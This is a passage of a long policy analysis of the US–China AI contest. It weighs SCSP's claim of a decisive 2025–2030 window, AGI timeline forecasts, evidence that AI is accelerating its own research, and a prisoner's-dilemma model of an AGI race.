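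*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) comes close to directly testing SCSP's complaint. In its experiment, a small model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting lowered its average escalation score by 57 percent and ended its use of nuclear weapons. Telling it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted responses lowered the score by 28 percent.

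Rehearsing escalation thus made the model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter could not tell whether this caution was wise, because they had no way to measure how well each country achieved its goals. A country that gave up everything it wanted would have earned an excellent score. If the Pentagon also judges its plans by how little they provoke the adversary, SCSP is right to object.

### Counting the risks of inaction

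The best answer to SCSP is that Washington should red-team both choices. Let *p* be the probability of war if the United States acts and *q* the probability if it does not. With the same values as before, acting is better when

1 > 1,000 × (*p* − *q*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3 percent. Reviewers who consider only the dangers of acting will weigh an expected loss of 3 against a gain of 1 and advise against it. But if waiting carries a risk of 0.25 percent, acting adds only 0.05 percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the gain, so acting is better. If the risk of waiting is 0.1 percent, acting adds 0.2 points, an expected loss of 2, and waiting is better.

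Waiting does carry risks. In November 2022 a stray missile, which Western governments judged to be Ukrainian, killed two people in a Polish village, and for some hours it was unclear whether Russia had attacked a NATO country. A longer war can produce more such accidents. Delay may also persuade a third country, such as China, that threats work.

This remedy has weaknesses. The risk of waiting is as hard to measure as the risk of acting, so advocates of either course can exaggerate the risk of the other. Officials also have more reason to avoid acting, because they will be widely blamed if they send a missile and a war follows, but hardly at all if they withhold it and an adversary grows bolder over several years. A second team assigned to argue how the adversary would exploit inaction could correct some of this bias.

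Written forecasts could correct more of this self-deterrence. Before each new weapon went to Ukraine, analysts could have recorded the chance that Russia would attack a supply base in Poland, cut an undersea cable or fire a new kind of missile within three months. After several deliveries, their superiors could have compared the forecasts with what happened. If the analysts had repeatedly given a 40 percent chance to events that happened 5 percent of the time, that would be good evidence of self-deterrence. Nuclear use is too rare to test this way, but the results would show whether the same analysts tend to exaggerate other risks.

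Rehearsing escalation does not have to make a government passive. In 1983, during the largest peacetime military build-up in American history, the Reagan administration held a secret war game called Proud Prophet, in which the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part. The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, and the game ended in general nuclear war. According to Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who was involved in the game, the result discredited several ideas for fighting a limited nuclear war. The administration continued the build-up but dropped plans that would probably have led to disaster.

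SCSP's complaint makes the most sense with the emphasis on "constant". Going over the same fears for every new request takes time that an adversary can use. Twenty-eight months passed between Sullivan's public refusal of ATACMS and Biden's permission to fire them into Russia. If a review had set conditions in advance, such as a North Korean deployment to the front, Biden could have made that decision in days. North Korean troops did arrive in Kursk in autumn 2024, and American officials cited their arrival as a reason for the change.

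## Why 2025 to 2030 is called the decisive period

In 2022, SCSP predicted that technology trends and the rivalry with China would "come to a head" between 2025 and 2030. By the end of the decade, it expected Americans to know whether free expression or censorship would shape the world. SCSP thinks little time is left, which is when delay does the most damage. A deadline like this affects almost every choice in a strategy. A government with five years would buy missiles and speed up permits for data centers, but it could put more of its money into schools if it had thirty.

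### Where the dates come from

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) set the first deadline, 2025. Schmidt and Work wrote in 2021 that "America's room for maneuver is shrinking", and they took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* called for the Pentagon to have the groundwork for using AI throughout the armed forces by 2025. By the commission's fairly modest standard, the military would be "AI-ready" when troops had basic digital skills and access to the networks and software they needed to use AI in training, exercises and operations. The Pentagon met part of this standard in December 2025, when it opened the GenAI.mil service to about three million soldiers and civilian employees. Skills take longer to provide than access, but nothing irreversible happened when the deadline passed.

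SCSP kept that date and added a second, calling in a summary of its 2022 report for laying the foundation by 2025 in order to win the technology competition by 2030. Parts of that foundation, including the White House technology council, did not exist at the start of 2025, but SCSP did not change the 2030 date.

SCSP chose these years for several reasons. It thought China had to carry out its main military and economic plans before an aging population and slower growth weakened it, so Chinese leaders might take more risks before 2030. Companies and governments were choosing the platforms on which they would run AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. The European Union and China were writing rules for the digital world while Washington debated. Finally, a presidential term would begin in January 2025, which left one full session of Congress to prepare for it.

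The last reason explains when Washington could act, but it would apply to any presidential term. The reason about rules has weakened since 2022, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the EU's obligations for high-risk AI, in some cases until December 2027.

The year 2030 also comes from Chinese planning. A plan Beijing published in 2017 called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. China had already set 2030 as its target for leading in every major part of the semiconductor industry, and its current five-year plan also ends that year. Planners tend to choose round numbers, and a 2030 target is little evidence of what would happen if China reached it in 2033.

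The military date is 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. SCSP cited General Mark Milley, who said in 2021, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that China wanted to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027 but that he saw no near-term intent to invade. In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Xi has removed many senior commanders, and in January 2026 China's defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general. The purge could delay readiness or make officers less willing to report problems.

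| Clock | Date | Who or what sets it | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | January 2029 | The US Constitution | A new president can continue the program or end it |
| Military | End of 2027 | Xi's goals for the Chinese armed forces | China has more options against Taiwan, which it may not use |
| Industrial | 2030 | Chinese government plans | Beijing reviews its targets and sets new ones |
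| AGI | Unknown | The pace of research | The first country to reach it may gain a large advantage |

These events could happen in any order, and preparing for each requires different spending. If China might attack Taiwan in 2027, a billion dollars is probably best spent on anti-ship missiles that can be delivered by then. If AGI is likely in 2035, the same money would do more good in research and power plants. The presidential term doesn't determine any of these dates.

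Other strategists expect a longer contest. The National Defense University's *Major Findings on Great Power Competition at Mid-Decade* predicts a long-term worldwide competition between the United States and China. SCSP itself wanted lasting institutions for a "multi-decade competition". A long competition is compatible with a decisive period before 2030 if those years settle who has the advantage afterward, but that claim needs evidence.

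### What a closing window requires

A window is closing for a country if four conditions hold:

1. The country has an advantage now.
2. The advantage will shrink if the country does nothing.
3. Action now would preserve the advantage.
4. The same action later would not.

Suppose a country makes the world's best batteries and a rival is five years from matching them. The country has a closing window if a subsidy would keep it ahead today but would be wasted in five years. If the rival is already ahead, the country has to catch up, which may be just as urgent but calls for different measures, such as licensing the rival's technology. If the lead is stable, the government can wait for better information. And if a later subsidy would work equally well, the country loses only the sales it would have made in the meantime.

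SCSP describes two closing windows, one for each country, which makes its argument harder to follow. If China is about to weaken, the United States will be relatively stronger in the 2030s, and Washington mainly needs to prevent a disaster until then. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made a similar argument in *Danger Zone* (2022), warning that a rising power is most dangerous when it sees its rise ending. But if the United States is about to lose its technological lead, delay favors China, and holding steady would be a mistake.

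SCSP suggests that technology could give China an "escape ramp" from its economic and demographic decline. This is plausible, since China's population fell for the fourth year in a row in 2025 and robots could replace some of the workers it is losing. But the decline would then matter less than the technology, and SCSP's case would again depend on whether the United States is ahead and for how long.

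### Where the United States is ahead

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who testified before a House committee in April 2026, provides the best recent comparison. His *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) covers most of the technologies that SCSP considers important.

| Field | Recent measure | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | The best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more" | United States |
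| Investment | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026; Alibaba plans about $53 billion over three years | United States |
| AI chips | Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent of China's market in 2025, but each is much weaker than Nvidia's best | United States |
| Electricity | China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 | China |
| Open models | Chinese models have more downloads and more derivatives | China |
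| Robots | The Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025; American companies lead in self-driving software and robotics models | Divided |

The United States invests far more than China. The four American firms planned to spend, on average, about nine times as much each in 2026 as Alibaba plans to spend in an average year. Yet American models are only months ahead in quality. Chan attributes China's ability to stay close partly to more efficient designs, which run only part of a model for each piece of text or store its numbers less precisely. Chinese laboratories also train their models on the answers of American ones, a method known as distillation, but Chan thinks this explains only part of their progress.

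China also has a large advantage in electricity. American data centers are on course to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9 percent of the country's electricity. If the plants that China added in 2025 ran at an average of only 15 percent of capacity, which is low even for solar power, they would produce about 710 terawatt-hours a year, more than those data centers are likely to need. China cannot use this electricity to build leading models without enough good chips, but it would benefit quickly if its chips improved.

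The phrase "closing window" fairly describes frontier models and chips, where the United States leads, but not electricity or factory robots, where it has no lead to protect. SCSP puts all of these technologies in one critical period, which obscures the difference between defending a lead and trying to regain one.

China may also not be trying to win the race to AGI, the one that most concerns Washington. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing to make models cheaper, spread them widely and put them into physical products. A few, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but Chinese policymakers mostly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and public services. Each country could therefore win the race it cares about. Chan worries that the United States will neglect everything else for "a giant, risky bet on AGI."

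However, Chinese priorities could change quickly if AGI seemed near, because factory robots and AGI systems both need chips, electricity and trained engineers. Beijing also has reason to play down any interest in AGI while it lacks the computing power to compete. Chan's account is good evidence of where China is investing today, but weaker evidence of what it would do after an American breakthrough.

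### Whether the lead is shrinking

The American lead over China in AI could stay at a few months and still grow in practical value, because models are improving faster than before. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks a model can complete half the time. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterward. If Chinese models are six months behind, American models could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long at the earlier pace and about 2.8 times as long at the later one.

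Chips show the opposite trend. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. Huawei, which made about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in 2025, was expected to raise production of its latest model to 750,000 units in 2026, and its rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000. Chinese factories aim to make five times as many advanced chips within one to two years. They lack the best chipmaking machines, so they have to expose each wafer several times with older equipment, which raises costs and ruins many chips. Export controls have slowed this progress in the near term, though Chan expects they may speed it up later.

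China's advantage in manufacturing could also help its AI models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, describes a second route to leadership in *Two Loops* (2026). Robots in Chinese factories collect data about physical work, companies use the data to improve the robots, and better robots go into more factories. The commission says only that such advantages "may compound", and nobody knows how much factory data would help a general model. But such a lead would be slow to reverse, because American developers could not copy the data from the internet and would first need robots to collect it.

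How easily a lead erodes also depends on what produced it. Negele and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most capable models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have, about every eight months, halved the computing power needed for the same result. Governments can block shipments of chips more easily than the spread of ideas, which researchers may take with them when they change jobs. The part of the American lead that comes from algorithms is therefore probably less secure than the part that comes from chips.

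### Whether later action would be too late

Many of SCSP's proposed measures take years to produce results. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. At that speed, a company would have had to start by mid-2023 to supply chips before the end of 2027, and by mid-2026 to supply them before the end of 2030. A factory started on the day Trump took office in January 2025 would open in mid-2029, after his term. If 2030 is a real deadline, it is therefore mostly too late to start new chip factories, though drones, stockpiles and security measures can still make a difference.

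The last condition is the hardest to meet, because latecomers often catch up in AI. Chinese laboratories did so with less money and weaker chips. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a customer who picks the wrong one in 2026 can switch in 2027. SCSP worries that countries will become dependent on one platform. This kind of dependence already exists among programmers, who have written AI software for Nvidia's chips for almost two decades and find it hard to move. But Chan notes that Huawei has made its newest chips more compatible with that software, which should make switching easier.

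Two events could make later action useless. One is the loss of Taiwan, since no later spending on deterrence would undo a successful invasion. The other is AGI, if the first system gave its owner a lead that kept growing, which it could do by improving its own successors. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical study that estimates a 40 percent chance that automated AI research would compress three years of progress into four months. A country six months behind when this began could end up a little over three years of progress behind. Without a speedup like this, 2030 would probably be another year in a long competition, so the case for a decisive period depends heavily on when AGI is likely.

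### When forecasters expect AGI

Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, which is close to the usual definition. They offer this range as a reason to prepare and attach no probability to it. They also collected forecasts that do include probabilities, most of them based on other definitions of AGI.

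| Forecast | When made | What it predicts | Chance at an early date | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | "High-level machine intelligence" | 25 percent by the early 2030s | The 2040s |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Late 2024 | AGI, including general robotics | 25 percent by 2027 | 2031 |
| Epoch AI's summary of expert judgments | 2023 | AI with effects like the industrial revolution | 25 percent by 2030 | The mid-2040s |
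| Epoch AI's summary of mathematical models | 2023 | The same | 8 percent by 2030 | The 2080s |

The Metaculus forecast can show how much of the probability falls within SCSP's period. If both dates refer to the end of the year, the chance rises from 25 to 50 percent over four years, or 6.25 points a year if the increase is even. By the end of 2030 it reaches

25 + 3 × 6.25 = 43.75 percent

In late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI roughly a 44 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

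Two of those years have almost passed. Spreading the first 25 percent evenly over 2025, 2026 and 2027 puts about 17 percent in the first two years. Assuming that no system meets the Metaculus definition by the end of 2026, the chance for the remaining four years is

(0.44 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. If the dates instead refer to the beginning of each year, 25 percent falls before 2027 and 50 percent before 2031, and the result is the same.

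This calculation takes into account that AGI did not arrive in the past two years, but leaves out everything else forecasters learned in that time, most of which points to earlier dates. Wiblin said in July 2026 that his forecast had moved about a year closer since January and that this was typical of the people he follows. He now finds fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, though he also thinks it could take until the mid-2030s. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who wrote in a personal capacity that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends."

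Automated AI research is a narrower achievement than AGI. A system might design better models but be unable to run a small shop, and AI managers have so far done poorly in experiments with real shops and cafés. Forecasts of 2028 for automated AI research and 2035 for AGI could both be right, and they would support very different deadlines.

Chip supply is another reason to pay attention to 2030. AI companies have increased their computing power partly by buying chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, games and other products. Wiblin expects them to be using a huge share of the world's chip production by 2030, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production does. If computing power drives progress, AGI may be more likely in any one year before 2030 than in the years just after it. This supports SCSP's dates better than the political calendar does,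 but it also means that a rival would have more time to catch up if nobody had reached AGI by 2030.

### How reliable the forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

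Some of the errors were large. Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

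Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. People can therefore extend a trend for a year fairly well but do worse when the trend speeds up.

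Almost all of these surprises came in tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on overall employment and economic output by now. Someone who adjusted every forecast by as much as the mathematics forecasts were off would probably predict AGI too early.

Small changes in a trend also move the dates by years. In 2025, Negele and colleagues calculated that AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2031 if the length of tasks it could do kept doubling every seven months. By July 2026, the best models were often completing tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. If that length doubled every four months, they would reach a working month of 167 hours between June and October 2027, more than three years earlier on the same test. Wiblin cautions that these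 tasks are well specified, and that models never complete about a third of the tasks at the limit of their ability, however often they try.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave dates for measurable steps, so actual progress can be compared with it. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to far exceeding human ability during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this sequence, unless AI speeds up the research enough to compensate.

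### Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development

Forecasts of AGI before 2030 often assume that AI will help researchers build its successors, and the evidence for this in late 2026 was mixed. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

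Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own loss, which has also fallen over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). However, OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, and the trend might differ for other kinds of text.

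Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to reason and carry out tasks. A laboratory could improve its pretraining loss quickly while its finished products improved at the usual rate, or the reverse.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it gained the benefits of two years of ordinary human research at once. If this is right, the steep fall should end once that backlog is used up. It would also show that a leading company can neglect an important method for two years and recover within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lost time in AI cannot be made up.

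A similar explanation may apply to Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the same forum, compares each company's results on a broad index of AI abilities. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have adopted the same technique later, with little help from AI systems that do research.

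METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a laboratory, but it settled less than one might hope. Evaluators had unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A president judging whether AGI was two years away or ten would face the same difficulty, with even less access to Chinese laboratories.

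The evidence that AI progress is fast is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. More data could soon show whether it is. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should fall more slowly during 2027. If AI is doing more and more of the research, OpenAI's loss should keep falling quickly, and other laboratories should begin to see the same fast decline.

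### Illusory windows and real ones

American strategists have been wrong about such periods before. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted more heavy bombers than they thought the Soviet Union had, probably because the same aircraft circled and flew past again. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 by 1960. Photographs from U-2 spy planes soon cast doubt on this "bomber gap", and the Soviet Union still had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in the early 1960s.

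Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, helped write the Gaither report of November 1957, which warned that Soviet missiles could threaten American bombers on the ground by 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap," an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, with satellite photographs available, American intelligence had cut its estimate to 10 to 25 launchers for long-range Soviet missiles. The United States had been ahead the whole time, but it kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The American lead was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

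SCSP acknowledges a "long history of misguided anxiety" in the United States, by which it means the fear that a free society cannot compete with central planning. The fears of the 1950s arose more specifically because analysts estimated what Soviet factories could produce and assumed they would produce it.

Some windows were real, though, and one closed sooner than Washington expected. The United States had been the only country with atomic bombs since 1945, and in mid-1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain used its window well. It began developing radar in 1935 and had a chain of stations working when the Luftwaffe attacked in 1940. Britain could not have built and tested that system in the summer of the attack, however much it spent.

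Rare earths show that a country can still act after falling behind, but at a disadvantage. The Mountain Pass mine in California once supplied most of the world's rare earths, but it stopped mining in 2002 as cheaper Chinese production took over. It has since reopened, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in its owner and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. Acting late was expensive, and it left American factories exposed to Chinese export restrictions in the meantime. Losing ground in chips or robots would probably be more like the decline in American rare earth production than like an invasion of Taiwan.

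Counts of the weapons that existed ended fears of the bomber and missile gaps. The number of AI chips that Huawei and Cambricon planned to make in 2026 is a forecast, as was the figure of 800 Soviet bombers. By early 2027, American analysts should be able to compare it with the number the two companies delivered.

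## Whether near AGI would justify a decisive national push

Even if a president knew for certain that AGI would arrive before 2030, it would still be an open question whether the government should rush to build it. A decisive push is a large, fast, government-led effort to reach AGI first and exploit the lead. The argument for one has four premises:

1. AGI may come soon.
2. The first country to reach it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
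3. A government push would make it more likely that the United States is that country.
4. The gain outweighs the added risk of accidents, war and concentrated power.

Forecasts support the first premise well enough that a government should plan for early AGI but not count on it. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

### Who has argued for a push

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a national push in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms and found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AGI systems to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. A country with a lead of a year or two might then have as decisive a military advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He predicted that the US government would start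 its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He later founded an investment firm that bets on the growth of AI.

SCSP made its case in terms of national competitiveness. In the Vision, it wrote that "the arc of history will bend" toward nations that understand AGI's potential and prepare for it. Its proposed AGI task force would include people from Congress, the executive branch, industry, civil society and universities. SCSP also considered it "imperative" that the public story about AGI not dwell mainly on the risks, since rivals were trying to reach AGI first. Yet the task force was also supposed to propose safeguards against misuse, and its members could hardly weigh the fourth premise without dwelling on the risks.

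In September 2024, Bajraktari published an essay in *Foreign Policy* called "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming". Four months later, SCSP reused the phrase in its memo to the incoming administration, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), whose stated objective is American "domination of the AGI Presidency". The phrase implies that AGI is one president's job, to be finished by January 2029.

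Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, only partly supports a decisive national push. In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), he called for "complete mobilization" and thought the country might have about 1,000 days, or until February 2028. He wanted faster military use of AI, many more power plants, tighter export controls and perhaps 20 more technology deals like the one the United States had just made with the United Arab Emirates.

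Beall distinguishes two races. He wants the United States to win the ordinary economic and military contest with China. He thinks nobody can win the race to superintelligence, which can be "only survived", because no one knows how to steer such a system reliably. He therefore also wants a treaty with Beijing and Manhattan Project-scale funding for research on controlling AI. A government that followed his advice would mobilize, but it would put much of its effort into safety and diplomacy.

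### What being first would be worth

A first-mover advantage is the benefit a state would gain from reaching AGI before its rivals, for as long as that benefit lasted. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), lists influence over technical standards, new markets, political leverage and military strength among these benefits. The study also assigns a benefit to the country that comes second, because it can adopt AGI after the first country develops it. The value of winning is the difference between the first country's benefit and the second's. If AGI produced a cancer drug, the second country might get it two years late. If AGI let the first country disable its rival's armed forces, coming second could be a disaster.

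SCSP's memo draws on both the case for gradual competition and the case for a decisive race. It describes AGI as the next technology to reshape the economy after mechanization, electricity and digital computing, and warns that the United States could cede leadership to China "over time". A gradual loss would give Washington several chances to notice and respond. But the memo's proposed remedy, a set of programs modeled on the Manhattan Project, fits a race in which the first country to finish gains a decisive advantage.

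The atomic bomb gave the United States less of an advantage than this comparison suggests. During the four years of the American monopoly, communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States had about 50 bombs when the blockade began in 1948, and responded by flying food and coal into the city.

Britain had a similar experience with battleships. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, made earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. Germany began building its first equivalent the next year. Britain still had more of these ships than Germany in 1914, but only because it had kept building them faster.

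A lead in AGI could last longer if the system improved itself faster than rivals could copy it. Otherwise, the leader would have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage before rivals caught up. A short lead would be most useful in cybersecurity and least useful in heavy industry, because six months might be enough to find and repair flaws in the software that runs American power grids, but not to build a chip factory or a fleet of submarines.

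Such a lead is also hard to use and protect at the same time. A company that sells access to its model lets rivals copy it through distillation. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a collection of the think tank's work on China, Chinese developers have used this method to advance faster than they otherwise could. A government that kept the first AGI off the market would slow the copying but give up much of the economic growth that made AGI worth having.

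In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes examines how the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI emerges. He takes seriously the possibility that China gets there first through a surprise breakthrough, and suggests that Washington might then steal the technology. American spies would have to relearn how, because it has been decades since they were organized to collect technological secrets. But if the country that comes second can realistically steal the technology, coming first is worth less, and China has more experience with such theft.

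Stokes also wants American officials to study whether they could stop a Chinese AGI by force, including preventive strikes on data centers. Beijing could make the same plans against an American AGI, and the risk of attack lowers the expected value of reaching AGI first.

Some of the worst dangers would remain whichever country won the race to AGI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries less about one great power defeating another than about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Daniel Remler of CNAS similarly wants officials to measure the absolute risks of Chinese models and stop thinking in terms of a race. A six-month American lead would not protect anyone from a terrorist using a slightly older model, unless health agencies had used those months to prepare vaccines and detection systems.

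### Whether AGI is the right thing to bet on

The second premise also assumes that AGI will arrive as a recognizable event. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* objects that no single AI threshold would give a country a decisive or permanent advantage. SCSP conceded much of this in the Vision, writing that "there may not be a single development" that results in AGI. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI with materially different benefits, a definition that already includes part of the case for a first-mover advantage.

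Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Ding, they argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organizations learn to use it. Even a system that met every definition of AGI would be slowed by hospitals' safety rules, companies' old software and managers' habits. In their view, AGI is not a milestone with sudden effects of its own, and governments would do better to make society resilient than to plan around its arrival.

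Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn applied a similar argument to American strategy in "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. They warned that the United States could fall behind in adopting existing AI, especially in its government and armed forces, if it chases superintelligence. Horowitz also co-edited the volume by Kreps and colleagues, so he has considered AGI and still objects. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to one finish line.

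AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, which makes early AGI harder to dismiss. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what happens after a breakthrough, and the small effect of AI on employment and output so far supports it.

The argument is weakest for cyberattacks, because a hostile government could use a new model the day it got one. It therefore lowers the expected economic value of being first much more than the expected value of having strong cyber defenses in time.

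### What a government could add

The third premise concerns how much difference a push would make, so it depends on how likely the United States is to be first without one. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. By SCSP's count, American private investment in AI was almost nine times China's in 2023.

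America's strong position limits how much a national push could improve its chance of reaching AGI first. If that chance is already 80 percent, a push can add at most 20 percentage points, and adding 10 would require eliminating half of the remaining chance that another country wins. The case for a push would be stronger if the race were even, but then its advocates could not also cite America's commanding lead as a reason for confidence.

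SCSP's memo argues that China is better organized to pursue AGI. It names two state-backed institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and notes that the United States has no named AGI program. It also cites China's lead in electricity, which American officials could help narrow by issuing permits faster. The institutes are weaker evidence than the electricity lead, because China's best-known models have come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

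The Wire China calls the story of a race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" and notes that companies use it to press their own demands. A developer that wants cheap power or light regulation has an incentive to say that the country will lose the race without them. Officials could test such a claim by asking what the company would build only with that help.

A government could probably help most with security. If Chinese spies copied an American AGI on the day its developers finished training it, the United States would gain almost nothing from being first. Companies can buy good physical security and software, but they have no counterintelligence service. Beall wants leading laboratories to follow rules adapted from those for defense contractors, though strict clearances could exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom the laboratories depend.

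A national push that took over the laboratories could reduce the chance of winning. Suppose the government moved researchers from three companies into one program on a military base. Some would refuse to go, and the rest would lose months adjusting to new management and equipment. The program would also pursue fewer ideas at once, unless officials kept the teams apart, as SCSP wanted to do by running several programs.

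### How a rival would respond

An estimate of what a push would add must also account for China's response. Abraham and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In their basic model, two similar countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. Exactly one country develops AGI. Accelerating makes a country more likely to finish first but takes effort away from reducing risks.

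Some illustrative numbers, which are not RAND's, show how the trap works. Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. Each country has an even chance of winning if both choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, its chance is 80 percent. An AGI built in a hurry also causes an expected harm of 20 to each country. Each cell gives the American result first, then China's.

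| | China keeps the baseline pace | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps the baseline pace** | 60, 60 | 20, 68 |
| **The United States accelerates** | 68, 20 | 40, 40 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by accelerating. It gets 68 instead of 60 if China keeps to the slower pace, and 40 instead of 20 if China accelerates. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 40, although both would have had 60 at the slower pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the study's title. When both accelerate, the American chance of winning is still 50 percent, but the world is certain to get the riskier kind of AGI.

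The result changes if AGI built in a hurry is more dangerous. If the expected harm to each country is 60, a country that accelerates alone gets only 36, so neither wants to speed up first. But if one does, the other is better off joining it, because it gets 0 by accelerating and −12 by holding back. Restraint is therefore stable only while each country trusts the other to hold back. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the first-mover advantage, though countries may still race.

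In these examples, leaders act on the harm they expect, whether or not they are right. If Washington and Beijing both put it at 20 when it is really 60, they will race and each end up with nothing. SCSP's wish to keep the risks from dominating discussion of AGI could encourage this mistake. But if the harm is close to zero, exaggerating it could lead a cautious country to give up an advantage for no reason.

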